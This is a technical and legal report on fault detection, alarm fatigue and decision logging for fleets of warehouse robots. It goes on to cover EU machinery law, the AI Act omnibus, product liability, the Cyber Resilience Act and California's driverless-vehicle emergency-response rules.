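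In the last row, the second signal wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms and correctly confirms 90% of the real faults that the check catches. A vibration sensor, for example, might confirm a suspected bearing fault. Requiring this confirmation means the fleet misses a fault every three or four days instead of every ten. The second signal also has to be independent, because two programs that analyse data from the same dirty scanner will tend to raise the same false alarms. A designer who can't accept the extra missed faults can use the second signal to rank alarms for the supervisor without suppressing any.

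Larger systems need even stricter alarm rules. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers a data centre in space with 100,000 measurements, each tested once a second. Limiting false alarms to one every ten days by thresholds alone would mean setting the thresholds about 6.8 standard deviations from normal, which makes slowly developing faults hard to detect. The same target for the warehouse's 144,000 checks a day requires about five standard deviations.

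The data-centre study recommends several layers instead. Fixed local limits deal with immediate danger, and rules about persistence and rates of change protect components. Combined residuals help identify the fault, and comparisons across the fleet help predict wear. The same division is sensible in a warehouse.

### How people respond to too many alarms

An explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people on 24 July 1994. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that a valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. Operators cannot diagnose a stuck valve when alarms arrive that fast, even if one of the alarms points to it.

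Researchers have measured the problem in more detail in hospitals. Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 intensive-care patients in 31 days. They examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly to an alarm when they had recently received more alarms that needed no action. Busy periods might explain part of this delay, but the finding fits the case of the Therac-25, whose operators had grown used to dismissing dozens of malfunction messages a day.

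*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that monitoring gives limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to intervene. An alarm that reads "Residual 14 high" gives a supervisor very little to work with. It is much more useful to tell the supervisor that robot 37 is braking 7% more weakly than usual, is carrying a heavy load and should slow to 1 metre per second until someone inspects it. Designers can also set alarm thresholds based on how many alarms a supervisor can properly investigate in a shift.

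### Tests on wind turbines and a rocket engine

In *Fault Detection under Uncertainty*, Martín Gómez, Greś and colleagues (2026) tested a fault detector on a simulated farm of seven floating wind turbines. A simplified physical model predicts measurements such as generator speed and blade angle, and the detector looks for a lasting shift in the residuals, the differences between measured and predicted values. The researchers introduced nine faults, one at a time, at an average wind speed of 13 metres per second. The detector found six of them, after 0.1 to 6.3 seconds, and had a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%.

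All three missed faults involved sensors that read 5% or 10% too high. One error was within the normal variation of the residuals, and another was small and lasted only 13 seconds. A separate detector designed for blade angles had found the third about 12 seconds after it began, so the data showed the fault, but the general-purpose detector was not sensitive enough to find it.

The researchers put avoiding false alarms first. They set the threshold with a formula that doesn't depend on the exact shape of the noise, which makes it cautious. They then applied the highest of the seven turbines' thresholds, 42% above the lowest, to the whole farm. False alarms may still be frequent enough to matter. The system processes data 80 times a second, so if 0.08% of these checks gave a false alarm, there would be one every 16 seconds on average, though they would probably come in clusters because neighbouring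 checks share data.

Martín Gómez and colleagues conclude that the missed faults limit the detector's use as the only protection in a safety-critical system. Nine faults are also too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Finding six of them is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 93%. The researchers generated data for ten wind conditions, from 5 to 23 metres per second, but report detection results for only one, so it is still unknown how the detector performs when the wind changes.

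*Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) shows why such changes matter. Its learned detector for the electrical system of a space launcher's engine missed about 30% of faulty runs on each of two test sets, but its false-positive rate was 3% on one and 6% on the other. If the warehouse's false-alarm rate also doubled, supervisors would face 288 false alarms a day, and the share of alarms that were real would fall to about 0.7%. Raising the detector's alarm thresholds reduced false alarms but made it miss more faults.

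Training data can cause part of the trouble. In the launcher study, the condition that one classifier was meant to detect made up 75% of the training examples but only 15% of cases in use. By the study's calculation, the classifier's threshold should rise from 0.75 to 0.83 to allow for this. Robot makers are likely to face a similar mismatch, because they have to collect or create many examples of faults to train a detector that will then monitor healthy robots nearly all the time.

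Published results also often leave out detection time, the measure that matters most for safety. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) compares methods mainly by their false alarms and missed faults, arguing that detection time depends heavily on how a system processes alarms afterwards. This is a fair reason to leave detection time out when comparing models, but a company choosing a detector for a machine that can hurt someone still has to measure the delay of the whole system.

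### The Independent Conformance Monitor

A monitor that is too slow to prevent an accident can still provide evidence about how a machine behaved. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (August 2026) specifies such a monitor for factory robots, including humanoids, called the Independent Conformance Monitor. The paper sets out eleven requirements, each with a test that an outside party can carry out.

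Unlike the monitor in a Simplex system, this one responds too slowly to be part of any loop that has to react to danger. Suppose it needs one second of data to establish that a warehouse robot is driving too fast. In that second the robot travels 1.5 metres, more than the 0.90 metres it needs to react and stop. The monitor's finding may help an investigator, but it should not be counted as protection for the picker.

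The proposal also argues that calibration error limits the smallest deviation the monitor can detect, and that averaging does not remove this limit. If single speed measurements have a random error of 0.1 metres per second, averaging 10,000 of them reduces it to 0.001. But if the instrument reads 0.03 metres per second too low, the average will be too low by the same amount. The monitor then can't reliably show that a robot is exceeding its speed limit by 0.02 metres per second, however many measurements it averages.

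A poor choice of reference can stop a check from detecting faults. Many checks compare a machine with its own earlier behaviour, and a machine that has just started may not yet be running normally. Suppose a robot's motor draws 6 amperes when cold and 4 when warm, and the monitor raises an alarm at 25% above the reference. If the monitor takes its reference when the motor is warm, the alarm comes at 5 amperes. If it takes the reference during start-up, the alarm comes only at 7.5 amperes, so a worn bearing that raises the warm current to 6 will never trigger it, and the record will look as if the robot had passed every check.

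This failure is worse than a noisy alarm because nobody has a reason to look for it. Engineers can guard against it by waiting for readings to settle before they set the reference, and by comparing that reference with those of the other 99 robots. They can also occasionally feed in a false reading of 5.5 amperes to check that the alarm still works.

The proposal includes no empirical tests. Its reasoning about calibration and start-up is sound, but it does not show how many real deviations such a monitor would find or how many false ones it would report.

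### What a useful record contains

When diagnostics miss a fault or find it too late, investigators depend on logs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends logging items ranging from software versions to human interventions, each of which helps rule out a different wrong explanation.

Small differences between clocks matter because an accident can take less than a second. Suppose a supervisor orders a stop 0.3 seconds after a robot hits a picker, and the server's clock is half a second behind the robot's. The combined log will show the order 0.2 seconds before the collision, and the robot will appear to have failed to respond. Regularly recording the difference between the two clocks lets an investigator correct the order of events.

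Recorded inputs and commands help investigators distinguish faults that look alike from outside, as with the pump and the valve. If a robot failed to slow down, its scanner may have missed the picker, its software may have misjudged the distance, or its brake may not have responded. Investigators can tell these apart only if the log contains the scanner's reading, the speed the software ordered and the speed the wheels reached. They also need the software version, because after an update the same inputs may produce a different command. A record of interventions shows whether the robot slowed down by itself or because someone pressed a button.

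*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) describes a system called TRACE that keeps an unalterable record of every decision and links each one to the sensor readings behind it. In one scenario, the system detected a worker 1.5 metres away and decided to stop. Outside reviewers can check such decisions against the safety rules without access to the learned model or its training data, so a manufacturer can keep its model secret. The reviewers still need measurements from the wheels or brakes to confirm that the robot actually stopped.

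Full records take up a lot of space. If each of the 100 robots writes 1,000 bytes ten times a second, the fleet produces about 86 gigabytes a day, and camera images would add far more. A common compromise is to keep detailed data briefly and save it permanently only around a hard stop, a collision or an alarm. This misses faults that trigger none of these events, so the operator should also save data from random periods of ordinary driving. European law sets minimum periods for keeping some records.

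Software can protect a log from alteration by adding a hash to each entry, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous hash. If someone later changes an entry, its hash and all the hashes after it no longer match. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the robot should regularly send its latest hash to someone outside the company, such as an insurer. Even then, the hashes prove only that nobody changed the entries after the hash was sent. If robot 37's scanner is five degrees out of line, the log will contain the wrong position for every picker the scanner detected, even if nobody has altered it.

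## What European law requires of machinery and robots

A company that deletes its robots' logs after a month may lose evidence of a fault before anyone looks for it. From 20 January 2027, European law sets minimum periods for keeping some of these logs. It also sets requirements for stop controls, remote supervision and protection against tampering. The four groups disagree about how detailed the law should be. Critics of remote control have the most to gain from binding rules, because owners can rarely detect a maker's hidden access. Fleet operators have reason to prefer broad goals, because they change their software every few weeks. Functional-safety engineers are used to laws that set the goal and technical standards that supply the numbers.

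Annex III of the European Union's machinery law, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, contains the health and safety requirements that a machine must meet before a company may sell it or put it into service. The annex is quite specific about some features, such as how an emergency stop button behaves, but sets no stopping distance, heartbeat interval or level of diagnostic coverage. The manufacturer must assess the risks, choose those figures and keep the technical documentation for at least ten years.

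### Which machines the Regulation covers

For most purposes, machinery means an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system that does not rely on human or animal effort. This includes warehouse robots but not fixed cameras with no moving parts. The Regulation excludes cars, most aircraft, and household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment, including most robot vacuums.

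Machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027 can stay on the market. If the warehouse buys 20 newly made robots in March 2027, they will work alongside 100 older ones that never had to meet the new requirements. The Regulation treats several machines as one if they work together "as an integral whole". It is unclear whether this includes robots that share little more than a route server. If it does, the stop controls must be able to stop all related equipment whose continued operation would be dangerous, so the warehouse would need some form of fleet stop.

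### From legal duties to engineering tasks

The main duties on diagnostics and shutdown could mean the following tasks for a new warehouse robot. The numbers refer to sections of Annex III.

| Legal duty | Possible engineering task |
|---|---|
| Protect safety software and data against corruption (1.1.9) | Accept only signed updates, and keep the stopping circuit's program on a separate chip |
| Identify the installed safety software and collect evidence of interventions (1.1.9) | Show the version on request, and log every change to software or settings |
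| Withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts (1.2.1) | Ensure that a stolen password, a replayed command or jammed Wi-Fi cannot drive the robot into anyone |
| Enable a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload (1.2.1) | Copy the log to a second place, in case the robot burns or goes to scrap |
| Keep a self-evolving control system within its task and space, and its safety decision records for one year (1.2.1) | Put a virtual fence in the stopping circuit, and store what the scanner detected and what the software decided |
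| Provide an emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute (1.2.4.3) | Make the scanner protect a picker who never reaches the red button |
| Prevent hazards when the power or network fails (1.2.6) | Fit a brake that closes without power and a clamp that keeps hold of the crate, and approve a response to a lost link |
| Provide a connection for fault-finding equipment (1.6.1) | Fit a socket that lets a technician read test results but not disable the stopping circuit |
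| Give the supervisor information, alerts and a few limited orders (3.2.4) | Build a screen that shows where each robot is, with commands to stop it, start it or move it to safety |
| Perform safety functions without outside help, even under remote orders (3.3) | Let the scanner stop the robot during a movement that the supervisor ordered |

The last duty puts into law the functional-safety engineers' main demand, that nobody's safety should depend on a server. The first three address concerns raised by some of the critics of remote control. An undocumented service like the one on the Go1 robot dog would be hard to reconcile with section 1.1.9, which requires that a connection to a remote device not lead to a hazardous situation. But the Regulation does not ban remote access by manufacturers, and they can meet that section by making the access safe, even if the owner cannot refuse it.

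Section 1.1.9 covers authorised changes as well as break-ins, as Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* emphasises. This is sensible because even an honest technician can set the scanner's warning distance too short. The fault-finding socket helps technicians find a worn motor, but an intruder inside the building could also use it, so the robot should log each connection to it and block changes while driving.

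Section 3.3.3 exempts a mobile machine's travel from all of section 1.2.4, which includes the emergency stop rules. The requirement for a red button therefore covers a robot's lifting platform but not its wheels. For travel, the robot has to slow down and stop safely under every load, speed, floor and slope that the manufacturer allows. If the manufacturer allows wet floors and water halves the braking rate, it has to plan for a stopping distance of 1.65 metres instead of the 0.90 metres needed on a dry floor. It would still be sensible to make the red button stop the wheels, since a picker in trouble will expect it to.

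Other duties limit how many alarms a designer can send to a supervisor. Section 1.7.1.1 prohibits overloading the operator with information, and section 1.1.6 requires designers to avoid monitoring that demands long concentration. A system that raises 144 false alarms a day for every two real faults would be difficult to defend under either. But section 3.2.4 requires a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation and movement. With 100 robots, the designer can meet all three requirements only by keeping the full information available and alerting the supervisor to a robot when something is wrong.

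### What the records must contain, and who can read them

The requirement to keep decision records for one year applies only to control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". On a narrow reading, this means software that keeps learning while the robot works. A broad reading would also include software that learned from examples at the factory and changes only with updates, like the warehouse robots' navigation software. Machine makers complained in 2025 that the meaning of a similar phrase elsewhere in the Regulation was unsettled. A manufacturer that wrongly relies on the narrow reading will have robots in service without the required records.

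The Regulation does not specify how detailed these records have to be. Full records for the fleet, at about 86 gigabytes a day, would take up more than 31 terabytes a year. If each robot instead recorded 1,000 bytes only when its software decided to slow down or stop, and did so 500 times a day, the total would fall to about 18 gigabytes a year. But these smaller records would leave out decisions not to slow down, which investigators most need to understand. Saving full data around each collision and emergency stop would preserve the most important of those decisions.

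Both kinds of record exist only so that a national authority can check whether the machine conforms to Annex III. The Regulation gives neither the warehouse's owner nor an injured picker a right to read them. It also does not specify who should store them, which matters if the warehouse goes bankrupt or sells its robots in the third year of a log that must be kept for five.

Authorities may not ask for the records often. According to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the Commission considers the bodies that check products on the market under-resourced. But these bodies can request source code if they need it to check a machine, and they can order a recall. If a machine meets every requirement but still endangers people, they can require the manufacturer to remove the risk or withdraw the machine.

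### When the supervisor's link fails

Under Section 3.2.4, an autonomous mobile machine must not be able to operate if its supervisory function is not active. Under Section 1.2.6, losing the network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. A robot that loses its connection in an empty aisle can satisfy both rules by stopping. But if robot 37 loses its connection in front of a fire exit, stopping there blocks most of the doorway, and driving clear means moving without supervision. The Wuhan stoppage showed how serious this conflict can become when a whole fleet stops at once, although the Regulation does not cover cars.

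A robot can presumably keep working through a short gap in the link, because the Regulation defines the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance". If "active" meant that the link had to work at every moment, fleets could hardly run, since a robot that receives ten heartbeats a second and loses 1% of them misses one about every ten seconds. The Regulation sets no limit on how long a gap may last, so the manufacturer has to choose one and justify it in the risk assessment.

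The word "operate" can also be read in more than one way. If it means carrying out normal work, a robot that drives two metres to clear a door and then stops is not continuing to operate. This is probably the best reading, because it gives both sections some effect and fits section 3.3, under which the robot must perform its safety functions by itself. On this reading, a robot that loses its link for longer than the chosen limit accepts no new jobs, completes only a movement that its designers approved in advance, and then stays where it is until the link returns.

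Another sentence in section 3.2.4 could be dangerous if a designer took it literally. It allows the supervisor to stop, start or move a machine remotely only when the supervisor can see the machine's working area and its protective devices are operational. These conditions are good for starting and moving, but they would also block a stop command when a scanner or camera had failed, which is when the supervisor might need it most. Section 1.2.1 requires that nothing impede automatic or manual stopping, so designers should always let a stop command through and apply the conditions only to starting and moving.

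The list of permitted orders is also short. It does not mention lowering a speed limit, so a supervisor who wants robots to slow down in a wet aisle may have to do it through the server that plans their routes. The list does allow a remote start, which would be forbidden if remote commands could only add restrictions.

The Commission's guide to the Regulation could settle some of these questions, but an expert group was still drafting it in April 2026. The Commission told the group that the guide would not be binding, so a manufacturer that follows it could still lose in court.

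### How the AI omnibus changed the rules

The Regulation was meant to work alongside other law on learned software, including the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which imposes additional duties on "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component of a product, if the law for that product requires an outside body to assess it. A camera system that detects hanging loads and stops a warehouse robot could qualify if its learned software is "self-evolving", because the Regulation requires an outside assessment of such safety functions.

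An annex to the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's duties for high-risk AI apply directly to products covered by Section A. For products covered by Section B, nearly all of these duties apply only if the EU writes them into the product's own law. Machinery was in Section A until July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it to Section B.

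The omnibus requires the Commission to fill the resulting gap by adding requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the machinery law. The Commission must do this through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers from the EU's legislators. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) lists the duties these rules must reflect, including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The camera system's manufacturer might have to show that the training images represent real warehouse conditions, such as reflective jackets and poor lighting, and report a serious injury if the system fails to detect someone.

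These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the act by the beginning of April 2028. That would leave manufacturers only four months to adapt to the final text, so an earlier date would be much better. Until the machinery law has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

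The omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's description of a safety function. A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only improves efficiency or convenience does not meet that test, but it is still a safety component if its failure would endanger people. A robot's design can therefore affect whether its software is a safety component. Navigation software probably is one if nothing else keeps the robot away from pickers. If an independent scanner and brake would stop the robot anyway, the manufacturer has a good argument that the same software is not a safety component.

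### The trade unions' objection

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, present the case of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). They imagine a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a worker. The driver brakes just in time, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They argue that the omnibus leaves workers facing two years of uncertainty, because nobody yet knows how fully the AI Act's safeguards will return, and that technical standards cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

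The AI Act's duties had not yet begun to apply to machinery, so the limbo changes less than it seems to. They were originally due to apply in August 2027, and Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the omnibus gave all AI safety components in products another 12 months. Machinery manufacturers would therefore have had until August 2028 even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The machinery law does have some AI-specific obligations, although Ståhl and Romani write that it has no equivalent ones. These include the one-year decision records and the outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions, but the law has no rules on training data comparable to the AI Act's.

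The unions' worry about what happens next is better founded. Under the old arrangement, the duties would have taken effect on a fixed date even if the Commission did nothing. Now they would not apply to machinery until the Commission adopted a delegated act, and a weak act could omit some of them permanently. Their request for a timetable with milestones is a modest way to reduce that risk.

### The industry's case against duplicate rules

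Machine makers argue that two laws covering the same component create extra work without making anyone safer. EUROGIP, a French organisation for preventing occupational risks, explains that after the omnibus a manufacturer should not need separate conformity assessments for an AI safety component under the AI Act and for the whole machine. This is a real benefit, but a smaller one than it appears, because the AI Act already let manufacturers cover its requirements within the assessment that the product's own law demanded. The unions emphasise such provisions. The change mainly removes the need to follow two sets of requirements that different officials might interpret differently.

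Raposo, a legal scholar who considers the AI Act too demanding, calls the omnibus "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has mostly gained time. Whether this is true for machinery depends on what the Commission adopts. If it copies the AI Act's duties into Annex III almost word for word, manufacturers will have nearly as much work as before, although they will only need to read one law instead of two.

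The industry has also asked for more time on cybersecurity. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, associations representing makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden machinery and materials-handling equipment asked the Commission in 2025 to postpone provisions on both AI and cybersecurity. In early 2026 they dropped the AI request and asked for sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 to start on 11 December 2027, together with the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for connected products. This would have delayed those sections by almost 11 months.

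The *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) from CECIMO, the machine-tool makers' association, warns of "double compliance cycles", in which a company redesigns a product for one law and then again for the other. IBF Solutions reports that the associations put the cost at more than €1 million for each platform architecture, the common design behind a family of machines, and at up to €5 million extra for some manufacturers. If the industry's own figures are right, small companies would be hit hardest, because a cost of €1 million adds €50 to each robot for a manufacturer that sells 20,000, but €5,000 for one that sells 200.

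The ETUC opposed the delay. It argued, according to IBF Solutions, that manufacturers had known about the hazards of remote access since the 2006 directive, and that those unwilling to prepare would not do so even with more time. The first point is strong, since attackers can exploit remote access before the laws are aligned. The second is weaker, because missing standards also delay companies that are willing to prepare.

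The Commission told its expert group in April 2026 that it did not foresee a delay. It was giving priority to EN 50742, a European standard on protecting machinery against corruption, which the standards bodies aimed to publish in October. Even if they met that date, manufacturers would have less than four months to apply the standard before the law took effect. The industry's complaint about timing is therefore fair, but it is at least as good a reason to publish standards earlier as to delay protection.

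### Why standards matter so much

Standards are voluntary, but manufacturers have a strong incentive to follow them. Once the Commission lists a "harmonised" standard in the EU's Official Journal, a machine that complies with it is presumed to conform to the legal requirements the standard covers. Without such a standard, the manufacturer has to show by other means that its design is safe enough.

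Some products must also be assessed by an outside organisation if a standard is missing. These include the warehouse robot's laser scanner, if sold separately, and the logic unit in its stopping circuit, which both fall under Part B of the Regulation's Annex I. Their manufacturers can assess them themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to carry out assessments. A shortage of cybersecurity standards could therefore send many scanner makers to the same few notified bodies at once.

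ISO 10218:2025, the industrial robot standard, has one part for companies that make robots and another for those that install them in a working cell. The revision sets out the required safety functions more explicitly than the 2011 edition and includes requirements for robots that work close to people. The standard would apply to a robot arm that packs crates at the end of an aisle. The mobile robots that bring the crates fall mainly under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks.

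*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed both parts of ISO 10218:2025 as harmonised standards under the old machinery directive in September 2026, but it also repeals that list from 20 January 2027. To keep its privileged status after that date, ISO 10218:2025 needs a new listing under the Regulation. When the expert group met in April, the European Commission had reviewed most of about 670 existing standards for such listing but had not yet published its first new list. It planned to add restrictions where an existing standard did not cover a new requirement, such as AI safety.

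The American counterpart, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts the international text with national changes, so a manufacturer can design one robot arm for both markets. Its legal role differs because the United States has no federal machinery law that requires a robot to meet such a standard before sale. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, has no regulation specific to industrial robots, but it can use a recognised standard as evidence that an employer knew of a hazard and had a way to reduce it. American law therefore leaves more to the employer and acts mostly after something has gone wrong.

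Standards can also conflict with the law. ISO is revising ISO 12100, the basic standard for assessing machinery risks, and the draft would allow other solutions where fixed or interlocked guards are not practical. France told the expert group that this appeared incompatible with the Regulation, which requires physical guards in certain places. Some members replied that guards should not be the only acceptable solution. A rule that prescribes a particular device is easy for an inspector to check, but it can exclude a better one developed later.

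### Robots that balance

The gap in the standards is widest for humanoids and other robots that have to balance. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarises a guide that covers five ISO texts meant to govern the safety of humanoid and legged mobile robots. None of the five had been published when the guide was written, although the machinery law applies to these robots from the same date as to other robots.

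Several requirements in Annex III are poorly suited to humanoid robots, which fall over if they lose power while standing. A machine must cut the energy supply to its motors after a normal stop, but section 1.3.1 also requires it to be stable enough not to fall during any action that involves it. In addition, a power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation.

Section 1.2.4.2 of the annex allows a machine to stop with its motors still powered if it monitors and maintains the stopped condition. An emergency stop must work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and may trigger protective movements where necessary. A humanoid robot that kneels before cutting its power could therefore comply. If current technology cannot achieve one of the annex's objectives, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.

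The law lacks the detail that a standard would supply, such as how fast the robot must kneel, how far away people must stay and how to test a fall with one knee motor disabled. Two manufacturers could reach very different answers and both declare that their robots conform. An outside body does not necessarily check them, because Annex I does not list humanoids as such, though it does list circular saws with manual feed. Adding humanoids to that annex until a suitable standard exists would be a reasonable precaution, and the Commission can do so if it finds that they present a serious risk.

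### Missing evidence in court

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, provides for compensation when a defective robot injures someone, which the machinery law does not. It covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. With a warehouse robot, the evidence for both may be in logs that only the manufacturer can read.

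Under the Directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has if a picker presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as a medical report and a colleague's statement that the robot did not slow down. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The manufacturer can try to rebut this presumption, for example by showing that someone had taped over the scanner.

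Even when the manufacturer discloses everything it has, technical complexity may still make the case excessively difficult to prove. The picker then needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely, and the court presumes whichever of these she could not fully prove. The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the robot violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. A missing brake test might meet that condition, but a missing log is less likely to, because a log helps to explain a collision rather than prevent one.

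Under the liability law, a picker generally has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and who is responsible. But the machinery law requires decision records to be kept for only one year. If she sues after 18 months, the manufacturer may have lawfully deleted them. It might then avoid the presumption for withholding evidence, but she could argue that the missing records make her case excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer can also be liable for ten years after it placed the robot on the market, and for up to 25 if an injury is slow to appear.

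Courts will also have to decide how the Directive fits with the machinery law's rule that these records serve "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity to an authority. A manufacturer may argue that this rule keeps the records out of a civil case. The picker can reply that the rule gives the reason the records must exist but does not protect them from a court order. The Directive's disclosure order applies only to the defendant, so if the warehouse operator holds the only copy, whether a court can obtain it depends on national law.

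A manufacturer would therefore be wise to agree with each operator in advance that both will keep copies of the full data after any injury, for at least as long as someone can sue. The records may prove that the robot was at fault, but without them the manufacturer may be unable to prove that the robot braked correctly, even if it did.

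## What the law requires of connected devices and driverless vehicles

After a collision in California, a robotaxi company must keep the sensor data from the preceding 30 seconds for three years. The EU's machinery law requires a robot's decision records to be kept for at least one year but does not specify how detailed they must be. Laws on driverless vehicles and connected devices contain other exact figures like California's. An exact figure is easier to enforce than a broad goal, but a company can sometimes meet it without removing the danger.

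### Features, results and response times

A law can require a machine to have a particular part, a company to achieve a particular result, or its staff to respond within a particular time. California's rules for driverless cars do all three:

| Type of rule | Example | How to test it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Each car has a voice link for emergency crews | Try the link in a few cars | The link works, but nobody answers |
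| Result | The cars pose no "unreasonable risk" | Review the company's evidence, then count injuries over many miles | Rare dangers, until someone gets hurt |
| Response time | Staff answer emergency crews within 30 seconds | Call at random times | Staff answer on quiet nights but not during a power cut |

Results matter most but are the hardest to test. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before ordinary-sized driverless cars can enter commercial service, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). One stage without a crash rules out, with 95% confidence, only crash rates above about one per 17,000 miles. At that rate, an average American driver would crash about every 15 months. The DMV therefore also requires a safety case, a structured argument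 with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Officials can examine a safety case before anyone gets hurt, but they need enough expertise to find its weak points.

Response times are much easier to check. If an inspector makes 59 calls at random times and someone always answers within 30 seconds, the inspector can be 95% confident that the company meets the limit on at least 95% of such calls. Inspectors should also test the line with many calls at once, because most random calls will fall on ordinary nights. If emergency crews make one ten-minute call an hour on average, two staff can answer about 99% of calls in time. At 12 calls an hour, the same two people would be busy all the time and the queue would keep growing. The company would need six people to answer about 98% in time.

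### Europe's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and can connect to a network or another device, including thermostats, cameras and warehouse robots. Cars and medical devices fall under other laws. Most of the Act's requirements specify results, such as protection against unauthorised access, but some set exact deadlines.

The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

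Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Where appropriate, products must install these updates automatically by default, but users must be able to postpone them or opt out. The law firm Osborne Clarke's guide *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

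The reporting duties cover products already on the market, but the update duties generally cover only products that reach the market from December 2027. So if a manufacturer learns today that attackers are exploiting a camera it sold in 2024, the Act requires it to report the problem within 24 hours but not to fix it.

Most of the Act's duties help to detect or prevent intrusions, and only some of them help with physical danger:

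| Duty | Use against intrusion | Use against physical danger |
|---|---|---|
| Report exploited vulnerabilities | Warns authorities and users of an attack | Little, unless the intruder can move the robot |
| Provide security updates | Closes the hole | None for a braking error that has nothing to do with security |
| Record internal activity, such as access to data and changes to functions | Shows who logged in and what they changed | May show that someone raised the speed limit, but not how far the robot took to stop |
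| Keep essential functions available after an attack | Limits what the attacker can disable | Keeps the heating on or the brakes working |
| Assess cybersecurity risks, including to users' health and safety | Identifies likely attacks | Identifies what an intruder could do with a moving machine |

Users must be able to opt out of the activity records. This protects the privacy of people at home, but a warehouse operator that opts out may be unable to find out why its robots sped up.

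The Act would have done little about the faulty Nest update, which drained thermostats' batteries but involved no attack. For consumer products, such dangers fall mainly under the General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024. According to Osborne Clarke, it requires consumer robots to be safe throughout their intended lifespan and requires manufacturers to monitor their safety and take corrective action. This duty covers faults as well as attacks, but manufacturers must work out which measurements would reveal a fault in time.

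### Britain's narrower rules

Osborne Clarke lists three main requirements in the UK's product security rules for consumer devices, which have been in force since April 2024: unique default passwords, a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and information about security updates.

The password rule is an example of a prescribed feature. An inspector can check compliance by buying two cameras and comparing their passwords. Mirai spread through default passwords, so a rule like this would have protected many of the devices it infected, at little cost to their makers.

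The update rule is much weaker. A manufacturer has to publish how long it will provide security updates, but it can choose a very short period. The three requirements also don't call for activity records or for telling the authorities about an attack. They can help prevent an intrusion, but they do almost nothing to detect one and nothing to detect a failing motor or battery. British buyers may get more protection than British law requires, because companies that also sell in the EU will probably design one product to meet the stricter European rules.

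### Thirty seconds to answer, two minutes to send an order

California adopted its new driverless-vehicle regulations on 28 April 2026, and the emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). During the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, a city dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo.

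California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* now requires a dedicated phone line for emergency officials. Someone with "situational awareness" of the car must answer within 30 seconds. Each car also needs a two-way voice device that lets nearby officials reach such a person just as quickly. Remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* applies the same duties to commercial services.

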